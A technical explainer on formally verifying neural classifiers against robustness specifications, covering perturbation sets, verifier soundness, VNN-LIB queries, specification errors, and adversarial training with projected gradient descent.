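# Proving neural classifiers robust against logical specifications, and how this compares with adversarial training

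## What it means for a classifier to be robust, and to be proved robust

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Its behaviour depends on many internal numbers, which are set by training on examples rather than by hand. It can classify nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still misclassify an altered copy that a person could not tell from the original. Researchers respond to this problem in two main ways. In verification, they write the wanted behaviour as a logical formula (the specification) and try to prove that the classifier satisfies it. In adversarial training, they attack the classifier during training, train it on the altered inputs, and then measure how many attacks still succeed. Both approaches produce a percentage, but the two percentages mean different things, and anyone obtaining or judging a robustness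 claim needs to distinguish them.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural classifier takes a list of numbers as input. For a colour photograph, these are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network passes the list through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In much verification work that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In the notation of *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), the classifier is a function $f$ that turns $d_0$ input numbers into $K$ scores, and the prediction is $\operatorname{argmax}_k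 f_k(x)$.

A network with two inputs is enough to make most of the later ideas concrete. Let the inputs be $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let there be two ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

$$\text{score of A} = h_1, \qquad \text{score of B} = h_2 + 0.1$$

At the input $(1, 0.5)$, the neurons output 1.5 and 0.5. This gives scores of 1.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so the network predicts A. Suppose A is the right class.

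An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2013. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes their finding that pixel changes too small to notice could sway the decisions of even the most accurate networks. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an image in which a little added noise changes a classifier's prediction from panda to gibbon. It also gives examples beyond images, including a recording that sounds to people like a question about the time but that a speech recogniser transcribes as an instruction to cancel a meeting.

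More ordinary data does not obviously fix this. Cordeiro and colleagues count robustness among the properties that a network cannot learn from data alone, because it covers inputs that are in no data set, so someone has to state the requirement separately.

### Making "slightly altered" exact

A proof needs an exact list of the alterations that count. The usual choice fixes an input $x$ and a radius $\epsilon$ (epsilon) and allows every input in which no single number has moved by more than $\epsilon$:

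$$\mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x) = \{\, x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

This is the perturbation set, a box centred on $x$. Papers often write the condition as $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Other shapes are possible, such as a Euclidean ball or a set of rotated images, and choosing the shape is part of writing the specification. Mangal and colleagues explain that the box was originally kept small so that people would not see the alterations.

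Most benchmark figures in this field come from image collections. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and researchers usually test classifiers on it at $\epsilon = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$. TinyImageNet has images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, and the usual radius is 1/255. Image files store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each number rise or fall by up to 2.

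Next comes a measure of how safely the network is right. The margin at a point is the score of the right class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x')$$

The classification is right when the margin is positive. Local robustness around $x$ is then the specification

$$\forall x' : \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; m(x') > 0$$

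or in words: for every point in the box, the right class has the highest score. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, use this form. Mangal and colleagues use a slightly different one, in which the prediction at $x'$ has to equal the network's own prediction at $x$. Under their definition a network can be locally robust around a photograph that it gets wrong, which is why reported accuracies also demand that the prediction be correct.

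Because the formula must hold for every point in the box, a single point with a margin of zero or less (a counterexample) refutes it, but no number of successful tests proves it. Checking every altered image is infeasible even when the images are small. A TinyImageNet image consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, and at radius 1/255 each number can take three values in steps of 1/255, or two if it is already at the end of its range. That makes roughly $3^{12288}$ altered images, a number with more than 5,800 digits, and the box also contains all the points between those steps.

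The network is locally robust exactly when the smallest margin in the box is positive. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) sets up verification as a minimisation of this kind, over the differences between the right class's score and each of the others. An attack computes the margin at points it picks, so the lowest value it finds is at or above the true minimum. A proof method computes a guaranteed lower bound on the true minimum. The specification is false if the attack finds a margin of zero or less, and true if the lower bound is above zero. If neither happens, the minimum lies between the two values and its sign is unknown.

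For the two-input network, setting $\epsilon = 0.4$ around $(1, 0.5)$ gives the box $0.6 \le x_1 \le 1.4$ and $0.1 \le x_2 \le 0.9$. The margin at its centre is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Moving $x_2$ down to 0.3 gives scores of 1.3 and 0.8, so the margin falls to 0.5. But $x_2$ can go as low as 0.1, and $x_1$ can change at the same time, so checking these two points doesn't establish whether the network chooses class A for every change of at most 0.4 per input.

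### Verifiers, sound and complete

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove that the network satisfies the specification or to find a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes the verifier's result as 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it proves or disproves every specification it accepts. The two properties are independent. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "inconclusive" would be sound.

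Completeness is less useful in practice than the name suggests. Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, and complete verifiers can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. People therefore run them with a time limit, and if a verifier reaches the limit without an answer, the input remains undecided, just as it does when an incomplete verifier fails to find a proof. Mangal and colleagues likewise note that an incomplete method's failure to prove robustness does not imply that an adversarial example exists.

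Soundness matters more to anyone who relies on the result, because a counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, while a claimed proof is usually hard to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition's rules, which reflect this. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it.

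A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that common attacks tend to miss, and used them to find bugs in well-established verifiers. The networks are artificial, but they also show that a network can survive an attack without being robust.

### Three accuracies and their order

Local robustness concerns one input. To describe a network, researchers check many test inputs and report shares:

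- Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Some papers call it clean or natural accuracy.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks.
- Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and around which a verifier has proved local robustness.

What one would like to know is a fourth quantity, the true robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and around which it really is locally robust, whether or not anybody has shown it. For networks of any size it is usually out of reach, but the measured figures enclose it:

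$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

Every image in the certified share is also in the true share, because a sound verifier proves local robustness only where it holds. Every image in the true share also survives the attacks, because no attack that stays inside the box can succeed on an image around which the network is locally robust. A stronger attack can lower the share that survives, and a better verifier can raise the certified share, without any change to the network.

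Certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy when both are measured with the same perturbation set and on the same test inputs. One of the TinyImageNet networks that De Palma tested has a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an empirical robust accuracy of 32.30%. This is possible because the certified figure covers only the first 500 test images, while the empirical figure is not restricted to them.

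The gap between these two bounds on the true robust accuracy varies a lot. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared methods of certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy reached 78.82% standard, 67.69% empirical robust and 64.41% certified accuracy, which leaves about 3.3% of the test images undecided. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses Euclidean balls instead of boxes as perturbation sets, and the gap for one of its networks widens with the radius. At 36/255, the network's certified and empirical robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 69.9% and 76.1%. At 108/255 they are 40.4% and 62.6%, so more than a fifth of the images are undecided.

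The gap can also be nearly as wide as possible. De Palma took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training. At 2/255, it classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier proved local robustness for 1.2% of the first 500. The other 98.8% are not necessarily vulnerable, because the attacks also failed on most of them. The true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

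A complete verifier can narrow the range from both sides, because each run that finishes within the time limit yields either a proof or a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks from certified training, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. The last column below is calculated from these results, assuming that every run without a proof or a timeout found a real error. The lower end of each range is the certified accuracy, and the upper end adds the share of runs that timed out. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has more neurons per layer.

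| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range left for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
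| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

In the first two rows, the narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher. However, the ranges overlap, so the wide network may well be more robust. The certified figures show only that the verifier could prove more about the narrower network in the time it had.

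All of these shares describe only the test images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proving robustness around a set of inputs gives no guarantee for the boxes around other inputs. Certified accuracy on a test set is a reasonable estimate of how often a proof would succeed on similar new photographs, but proving robustness around any particular new photograph requires running the verifier again.

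### The order of the work

Anyone who needs a robustness claim, whether for the two-input network or a real one, would begin by specifying which inputs it covers and which outputs it allows. They would try attacks next, because attacks take little compute and a single counterexample disproves the claim. If the attacks fail, a verifier can try for a proof. If the proof fails too, the remaining option is often to train the network differently, so that a verifier can handle it. That tends to lower standard accuracy, so they would have to choose between a network that is easier to verify and one that does better on ordinary inputs and against known attacks. Finally, they would check that the proof applies to the deployed program, since a verifier may reason about exact real numbers while the program computes with rounded ones.

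## Writing the specification

The wish "a small change to a photograph should not change the answer" leaves two things open: which changes count as small, and what counts as the same answer. A specification settles both by joining a condition $P$ on the input to a condition $Q$ on the output:

$$\forall x : \quad P(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; Q(f(x))$$

Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as the form verifiers typically accept, with linear inequalities in both conditions. For the two-input network, $P$ is the box $0.6 \le x_1 \le 1.4$, $0.1 \le x_2 \le 0.9$, and $Q$ is the inequality "score of A > score of B". The verifier checks only the formula, so a mistake in $P$ or $Q$ carries over into the guarantee.

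### Four definitions of robustness

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, found that different training methods imply different formulas for robustness, and compared four of them. All four have the same input condition, $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$. They differ in what must then hold at $x'$:

| Definition | Output condition | Number to choose besides $\epsilon$ |
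|---|---|---|
| Class robustness | $\operatorname{argmax}_k f_k(x') = y$ | none |
| ε-δ robustness | $\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \le \delta$ | $\delta$, the allowed change in the output |
| Lipschitz robustness | $\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \le L \, \lVert x' - x \rVert$ | $L$, the allowed change in the output per unit of change in the input |
| Strong classification robustness | $f_y(x') > \eta$ | $\eta$, the lowest acceptable score for the right class |

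Class robustness is the local robustness defined earlier, and certified accuracy normally refers to it.

Lipschitz robustness with constant $L$ implies ε-δ robustness with $\delta = \epsilon L$, because $\lVert x' - x \rVert$ is at most $\epsilon$ inside the perturbation set and the output therefore changes by at most $\epsilon L$. The converse fails for any given $L$, because the output could rise by $\delta$ within a tiny distance of $x$ and then stay flat.

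Strong classification robustness implies class robustness if the network ends in a softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive numbers adding up to 1, and $\eta$ is at least 0.5. When the right class has more than half of the total, no other class can have as much. With $\eta = 0.4$ the implication can fail, since the right class could have 0.45 and another class 0.50. The converse fails too, because a class can win with 0.4 against 0.3 and 0.3. In the two-input network with a softmax added, $\eta = 0.52$ requires a margin above $\ln(0.52/0.48) \approx 0.08$, so a point with a margin of 0.05 would get the right class and still violate the specification. In practice, the network may not end in a softmax. Casadio and colleagues left it out of their networks because their verifier, Marabou, could not handle it, and a raw score above 0.52 does not show that a class has won.

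In general, neither pair implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an ambiguous handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. If a small alteration raises the confidence to 91%, the class stays the same but the output changes a lot, so class robustness holds but ε-δ robustness with a small $\delta$ does not. If the alteration instead lowers the confidence to 49% and the network switches to 9, class robustness fails, but ε-δ robustness can still hold because the output has barely changed.

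The definitions do connect when the margin at $x$ exceeds $2\delta$. If no score can change by more than $\delta$, the margin can shrink by at most $2\delta$, so the class cannot change. In the two-input network, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each change by at most twice the largest change in an input, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so $L = 2$. At $\epsilon = 0.4$ this gives $\delta = 0.8$. The margin could then shrink by as much as 1.6, which is more than the margin of 0.9 at the centre, so the bound does not settle whether the class can change. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ the margin can shrink by at most 0.8, so the network chooses class A throughout the smaller box.

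Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification definitions where possible, because they can make contradictory demands near a decision boundary (the set of inputs where the two top classes tie). That is a fair objection for ambiguous images, but a system that acts only on the predicted class will act differently when a score of 51% becomes 49%, and its owner probably cares about that. An ε-δ specification makes more sense where later software uses the scores themselves. Lipschitz robustness is stronger than ε-δ robustness but is the hardest of the four to interpret. Few people could say what it means for class probabilities to change by at most twice the distance between two images. It is also hard to verify, and Marabou could not establish it for any test image in their experiments.

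### Conditions beyond pixel boxes

Nothing in the form $P \Rightarrow Q$ requires a photograph, a label or a radius. The oldest benchmark in the field concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks take five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder, among them distance, angles and speeds, and choose between five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The engineers who designed the software wrote its properties from their knowledge of flying. Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, and forbids the network to advise "clear of conflict". The input condition is an interval for each measurement. As Ladner and colleagues point out, the system follows the advisory with the lowest output, so the property becomes

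$$x \in \text{Ahead and approaching} \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists j \ne \text{clear} : \; f_j(x) < f_{\text{clear}}(x)$$

Someone used to image classifiers could easily assume that the network chooses the option with the highest output, and so write the inequality backwards. The verifier would then prove or refute a formula that has little to do with safety.

Text needs a different kind of input condition, because a sentence has no pixels to nudge. In the safeNLP benchmark, also part of the annual verification competition, a language model called Sentence-BERT supplies an embedding of each sentence, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network then sorts the embeddings into two classes. One of the two data sets concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is a machine. The benchmark's creators generated variants of each positive sentence by altering characters and words and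 by having another language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. Writing $e(s_1), \dots, e(s_n)$ for the embeddings of the variants, they took the smallest box containing them all:

$$\min_j e(s_j)_i \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; \max_j e(s_j)_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 30$$

The sides of this hyper-rectangle have different lengths, so it fits the variants more closely than a cube of fixed radius would. The specification requires the network to assign the positive class to every point in it. Even if this is proved, a rephrasing that nobody generated may have an embedding outside the hyper-rectangle, where the proof doesn't apply. Many points inside it may correspond to no sentence, so it may be impossible to turn a counterexample, which is a list of 30 numbers, back into something a user could type. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this separation between the objects people care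 about and the numbers a network receives.

Some changes have no convenient formula even in pixels. Nobody can write down a few inequalities that describe a street sign in snow. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a generative network to define the perturbation set instead. The network $G$ takes a photograph $x$ and a short list of latent numbers, and produces an altered photograph. Two further networks, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, supply a typical latent value for $x$ and a scale for departures from it. The perturbation set is

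$$S(x) = \{\, G(x,\; \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \lVert z \rVert \le r \,\}$$

and the specification requires the right class for every image in $S(x)$. To verify it, they connect the output of the generator to the input of the classifier and treat the two as one network. The photograph is fixed, so only $z$ varies, and the question is again about a simple set around one point, although the combined network is larger. Image generators commonly end in S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, for which most verifiers had only loose bounds, so Wu and colleagues also had to develop a way of tightening them.

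The guarantee is therefore limited by the quality of the generator. The radius $r$ multiplies $\sigma(x)$ rather than measuring a distance in pixels, so the same $r$ allows different amounts of fog on different photographs, and radii for two different generators are not comparable. Wu and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that if the generator's training loss is low enough, then with high probability some latent point near the centre yields an image within a small distance $\beta$ of a real altered photograph. The real photograph may still lie just outside the set, in which case the proof covers only the generated image near it.

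When verification fails, a person can inspect the image generated from the counterexample, which is easier to judge than a list of 30 embedding numbers. If the image is a believable foggy photograph, the classifier is at fault. If it is a smear that no camera would record, the generator needs more training data in that region. However, inspection can't reveal conditions the generator leaves out. If the generator never learned to produce heavy fog, the proof succeeds without covering it, and there is no counterexample to inspect.

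### The question as a VNN-LIB query

Most verifiers read specifications in a text format called VNN-LIB. The network itself comes in a separate file, normally in a format called ONNX. A VNN-LIB file describes a search for an input that satisfies every listed assertion at once, whereas a robustness specification is a statement about all inputs. The two fit together through negation:

$$\neg\, \forall x : \big(P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))\big) \quad\text{is the same as}\quad \exists x : \; P(x) \wedge \neg Q(f(x))$$

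So the author of the query describes a counterexample. For the two-input network, that is a point in the box at which A does not beat B. In version 1.0 of the format, where `X0` and `X1` stand for the inputs and `Y0` and `Y1` for the scores of A and B, the query is:

```
(assert (<= 0.6 X0))
(assert (<= X0 1.4))
(assert (<= 0.1 X1))
(assert (<= X1 0.9))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The first four lines are $P$. The last is the negation of $Q$, and it counts a tie as a violation. If some input satisfies all five lines, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. If the verifier establishes that no input does, the query is unsatisfiable. An unsatisfiable query therefore proves the original formula, because it means the box contains no counterexample.

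With more classes, the negated condition needs several comparisons, joined by `or` or `and` depending on the property. A ten-class network violates class robustness if any of the nine wrong classes scores at least as high as the correct one, so the last line becomes nine comparisons joined by `or`. A network violates Property 3 of ACAS Xu if the "clear of conflict" output is lower than or equal to every other output, so the author must join the comparisons with `and`.

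Version 1.0 was easy for programs to read, but it had serious gaps that *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) aims to close. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and developers of verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It had no types, so users could not state whether numbers were exact reals or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. It had no formal semantics, so no one could prove that a tool reading or writing the format was correct. It also allowed only one network, with one input and one output.

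People worked around the last restriction by changing the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller in which the permitted output depends on the input. The benchmark's creators added a connection that copies the inputs into the output, so that the query could refer to both. In another benchmark, on electrical power grids, the conditions involve sines and cosines, which the format did not support, so the creators built the conditions into the network as extra layers. Such changes may be harmless, but the verifier then checks a different network from the one that people deploy.

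In version 2.0, published in May 2026, a query starts with its version number and declares its networks before the assertions. The two-input network's declaration, with the first pair of bounds, looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.4)))
```

The word `real` explicitly permits treating the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though the deployed program rounds. To get an answer about the rounded arithmetic, an author has to write a type such as `float32` instead. A network may now have several inputs and outputs, and assertions can refer to values in its hidden layers.

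A query may also declare several networks, or the same network more than once. To express monotonicity, the requirement that raising a certain input never lowers the output, the query declares two copies of one network, and the verifier searches for a pair of inputs that violates the order. A query can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network and its compressed version. Roy and colleagues expect verifiers to work much faster when given these relationships, because they can reuse bounds from one network for the other. The supported arithmetic is unchanged, so queries still cannot use sines and cosines.

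The format has been adopted quickly. At the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 specification, and four benchmarks in the secondary track were available only in that version.

### From a readable specification to queries

Both versions are tedious to write by hand. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness query for a network with 792 inputs that takes a couple of thousand lines, although the property can be written mathematically in one. Whoever writes the query must also negate the property and convert every physical quantity into the scaled numbers that the network receives, and errors in the resulting file are hard to spot.

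Higher-level languages leave these steps to a program. One is Vehicle, whose compiler Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe. Suppose the two inputs of the example network are sensor readings $u_1$ and $u_2$ divided by 100. An author could then write the specification in the sensor's own units: for every $u$ with $60 \le u_1 \le 140$ and $10 \le u_2 \le 90$, the network $f(u/100)$ gives A a higher score than B. The compiler proceeds roughly as follows:

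1. It replaces "for every" by "there is" and negates the rest, pushing the negation inwards until it reaches the comparison of scores, which becomes "A's score is at most B's". It also records that the final answer needs reversing.
2. It replaces $f(u/100)$ by a new output variable $Y$, introduces an input variable $X$, and notes the equation $X = u/100$.
3. VNN-LIB has variables only for what enters and leaves a network, so $u$ has to disappear. The compiler solves the equation, obtains $u = 100X$, and substitutes it. The condition on the first reading becomes $60 \le 100 X_0 \le 140$.
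4. If the network occurs several times with inputs that are provably equal, it keeps one occurrence, because every further copy can make the verifier's task much harder. It then writes out the query.

A specification with several cases can produce several queries and a record of how to combine their answers. Daggitt and colleagues compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties, written in units such as radians and metres per second, into 42 queries in about half a second. For robustness specifications, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, up to the 6,000 they tried.

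The compiler can eliminate $u$ only if it can solve the equation, which limits how a specification can transform the inputs. It also rejects specifications that alternate between "for every" and "there is", such as "for every photograph there is a radius within which the class never changes". A query is a single search for a violating input, and that statement can't be reduced to one.

Vehicle can also connect a specification to a data set. The user writes the robustness condition once and gets a separate true-or-false result for each image. A well-written condition requires the altered image to be valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1, which is easy to forget when writing a query by hand. Without this requirement, a verifier may return a "counterexample" that no image file can store.

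### How a specification goes wrong

If the radius is too large, the specifications for two inputs with different classes can contradict each other. Suppose the example network has a second input, $(1, -0.2)$, with right class B. A radius of 0.4 around it gives $-0.6 \le x_2 \le 0.2$. The box around $(1, 0.5)$ begins at $x_2 = 0.1$, so the two boxes overlap, and the point $(1, 0.15)$ would have to belong to both classes. No network can satisfy both specifications. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 causes this conflict between any two images with different classes, because both boxes contain the same uniform grey image.

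A counterexample that a person would also assign to the other class is a sign that $\epsilon$ is too large. Searching the data set beforehand for two differently labelled inputs that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ in every coordinate can catch some cases. Finding no such pair does not prove that $\epsilon$ is small enough, since a box can cross into another class where the data set has no example.

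A specification's input set can omit realistic changes. Brightening a whole photograph by 10/255 looks minor to a person but falls outside a box of radius 8/255. Even a specification that covers the right kind of change can allow too little of it. One competition benchmark covers camera movement for indoor robots, but Ladner and colleagues give typical radii of 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees, and a robot's camera will presumably shake by more than a hundredth of a millimetre. The verifier's output won't show this mistake, because the proof succeeds and is correct. The only way to notice it is to collect images altered in ways that really occur, then check whether they fall inside the set and how the network classifies them.

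If someone mislabels the input $(1, 0.5)$ as B, the unaltered input already violates the specification, since the network gives A 1.5 and B 0.6. A counterexample at distance zero is therefore a sign that either the network or the label is wrong, and someone has to inspect the input to find out which. It is worse if the network has learned the mistake from similar mislabelled examples, because it may then predict B throughout the box, and the verifier will prove the wrong answer robust. Comparing the network's prediction at $x'$ with its prediction at $x$ removes the dependence on labels, but the verifier can still prove a wrong answer robust.

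**An empty input condition.** If someone swaps the first two bounds in the query above, `X0` must be at least 1.4 and at most 0.6. No number satisfies both, so the verifier correctly answers "unsatisfiable" for any network, and the user might mistake this for a proof about the network being tested. Proofs that arrive almost instantly for every network are a warning sign. A more reliable test is to delete the assertion about the outputs and run the query again. The query should then be satisfiable, and the original input should be one of the solutions.

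If the negation is forgotten and the last line is `(>= Y0 Y1)`, the query describes the wanted behaviour. The verifier then returns "satisfiable" with an input that the network classifies correctly, and running that input through the network reveals the error. But if the network scores B higher everywhere in the box, the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", and a network that is wrong at every point would appear to have passed. Trying the query on a network known to be bad is a simple precaution.

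### What proofs around test points establish about new inputs

Ideally, a specification would cover every input a network will meet in use. Researchers call this set the data manifold, and nobody has a mathematical description of it for photographs. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute is a union of small regions around known data points. These regions cover the manifold only sparsely. For example, a second photograph of the same street, taken a step to the left, will differ from the first by far more than 8/255 in many pixels, so the proof for the first does not cover it.

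The ACAS Xu properties don't have this limitation. Property 3 covers all measurements within given intervals, not just those near recorded flights. Once a verifier has proved the property for a network, it holds for every future encounter whose measurements fall within those intervals. The engineers could define the property by intervals because distance and direction have a meaning that a single pixel lacks.

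No useful classifier can satisfy global class robustness, which requires class robustness around every possible input. If a network predicts more than one class, some points that are arbitrarily close together lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary and have different classes. Casadio and colleagues note that ε-δ and Lipschitz robustness avoid this problem because they limit the change in the output and allow the class to change gradually. Cordeiro and colleagues mention another option, confidence-based robustness, which allows the class to change only close to the boundary. These specifications compare two freely varying inputs, which is one reason to want two copies of a network in a query. They are also much harder to verify than robustness within a box around one point.

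For photographs, certified accuracy is an estimate of how often a proof will succeed on new images. If the test images are a random sample from the same source as the new ones, and certified accuracy is near one third, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way with 500 test images and about one with 10,000. If the source changes, for example to a different camera, the estimate no longer applies, but each proof remains valid for its own box.

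When an operator runs the verifier on a new photograph, the photograph has no label yet, so the specification has to refer to the network's own prediction. A proof then shows that no alteration within the radius would change the prediction, but the operator can judge whether the prediction is correct only from the network's accuracy on labelled images.

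## Attacking the network and training on the attacks

Random alterations rarely produce a counterexample, so attackers treat the search as an optimisation problem. They start at the original input and move through the perturbation set in whatever direction makes the network do worse. Adversarial training uses the points they reach as training examples.

### Projected gradient descent

An attack uses a measure of how badly the network does at a point, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the softmax assigns to the right class. With two classes, $L = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin.

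The gradient of the loss states how fast the loss rises as each number rises. In ordinary training, people use the gradient with respect to the weights and leave the input alone. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient with respect to the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies this rule repeatedly:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

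1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each input number by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. The box lets every pixel move by $\epsilon$ regardless of the others, so even a pixel with a small gradient may as well move the full distance.
4. Project the result back ($\Pi$): any number that has left the box returns to the nearest allowed value. For images, pixels must also stay between 0 and 1.
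5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

In the two-input network at $(1, 0.5)$, both neurons are active, so the margin is $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2 + 0.1) = 2x_2 - 0.1$ and its gradient is $(0, 2)$. Changing $x_1$ slightly has no effect, and lowering $x_2$ lowers the margin. With a step size of 0.2, the attack goes as follows:

| Step | Point, radius 0.4 | Margin | Point, radius 0.5 | Margin |
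|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.5) | 0.9 | (1, 0.5) | 0.9 |
| 1 | (1, 0.3) | 0.5 | (1, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0.1) | 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| 3 | (1, 0.1) | 0.1 | (1, 0) | −0.1 |

In both runs, the third step reaches $(1, -0.1)$, which is outside the box, and the projection moves it back to the edge. The projected point is a counterexample at radius 0.5, but the attack fails at radius 0.4.

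The failed attack shows only that the smallest margin in the box is at most 0.1. Every point the attack tried has $x_1 = 1$, and the formula $2x_2 - 0.1$ holds only while both neurons are active. The attack never evaluated the network near the corner $(0.6, 0.9)$, where $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$, so the second neuron outputs zero and the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.1$. Attackers often restart PGD from several random points to cover more of the box.

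### Training on the attacked inputs

Adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard formulation, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled inputs. The inner maximum is the loss at the worst altered version of each input, and the outer minimum is over the weights. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. It runs PGD on a batch of images with the weights fixed, then updates the weights with the altered images fixed.

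A small example shows why this differs from ordinary training. Suppose training can change only the constant in the score of B, which starts at $b = 0.1$, and the radius is 0.5. The derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ is $1/(1 + e^m)$. At the unaltered input this is 0.289, so one update with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers $b$ to 0.042. The margin at the attacked input, $(1, 0)$, is $-b$, which is still negative, so the attack still succeeds. At the attacked input the derivative is 0.525, so the same update lowers $b$ to −0.005, just enough for the network to classify $(1, 0)$ as A. The correction is larger because the network was wrong at the attacked input, where the loss is steeper.

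For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues use ten PGD steps of 2/255, though eight would be enough to cross the box. They estimate that each training iteration takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

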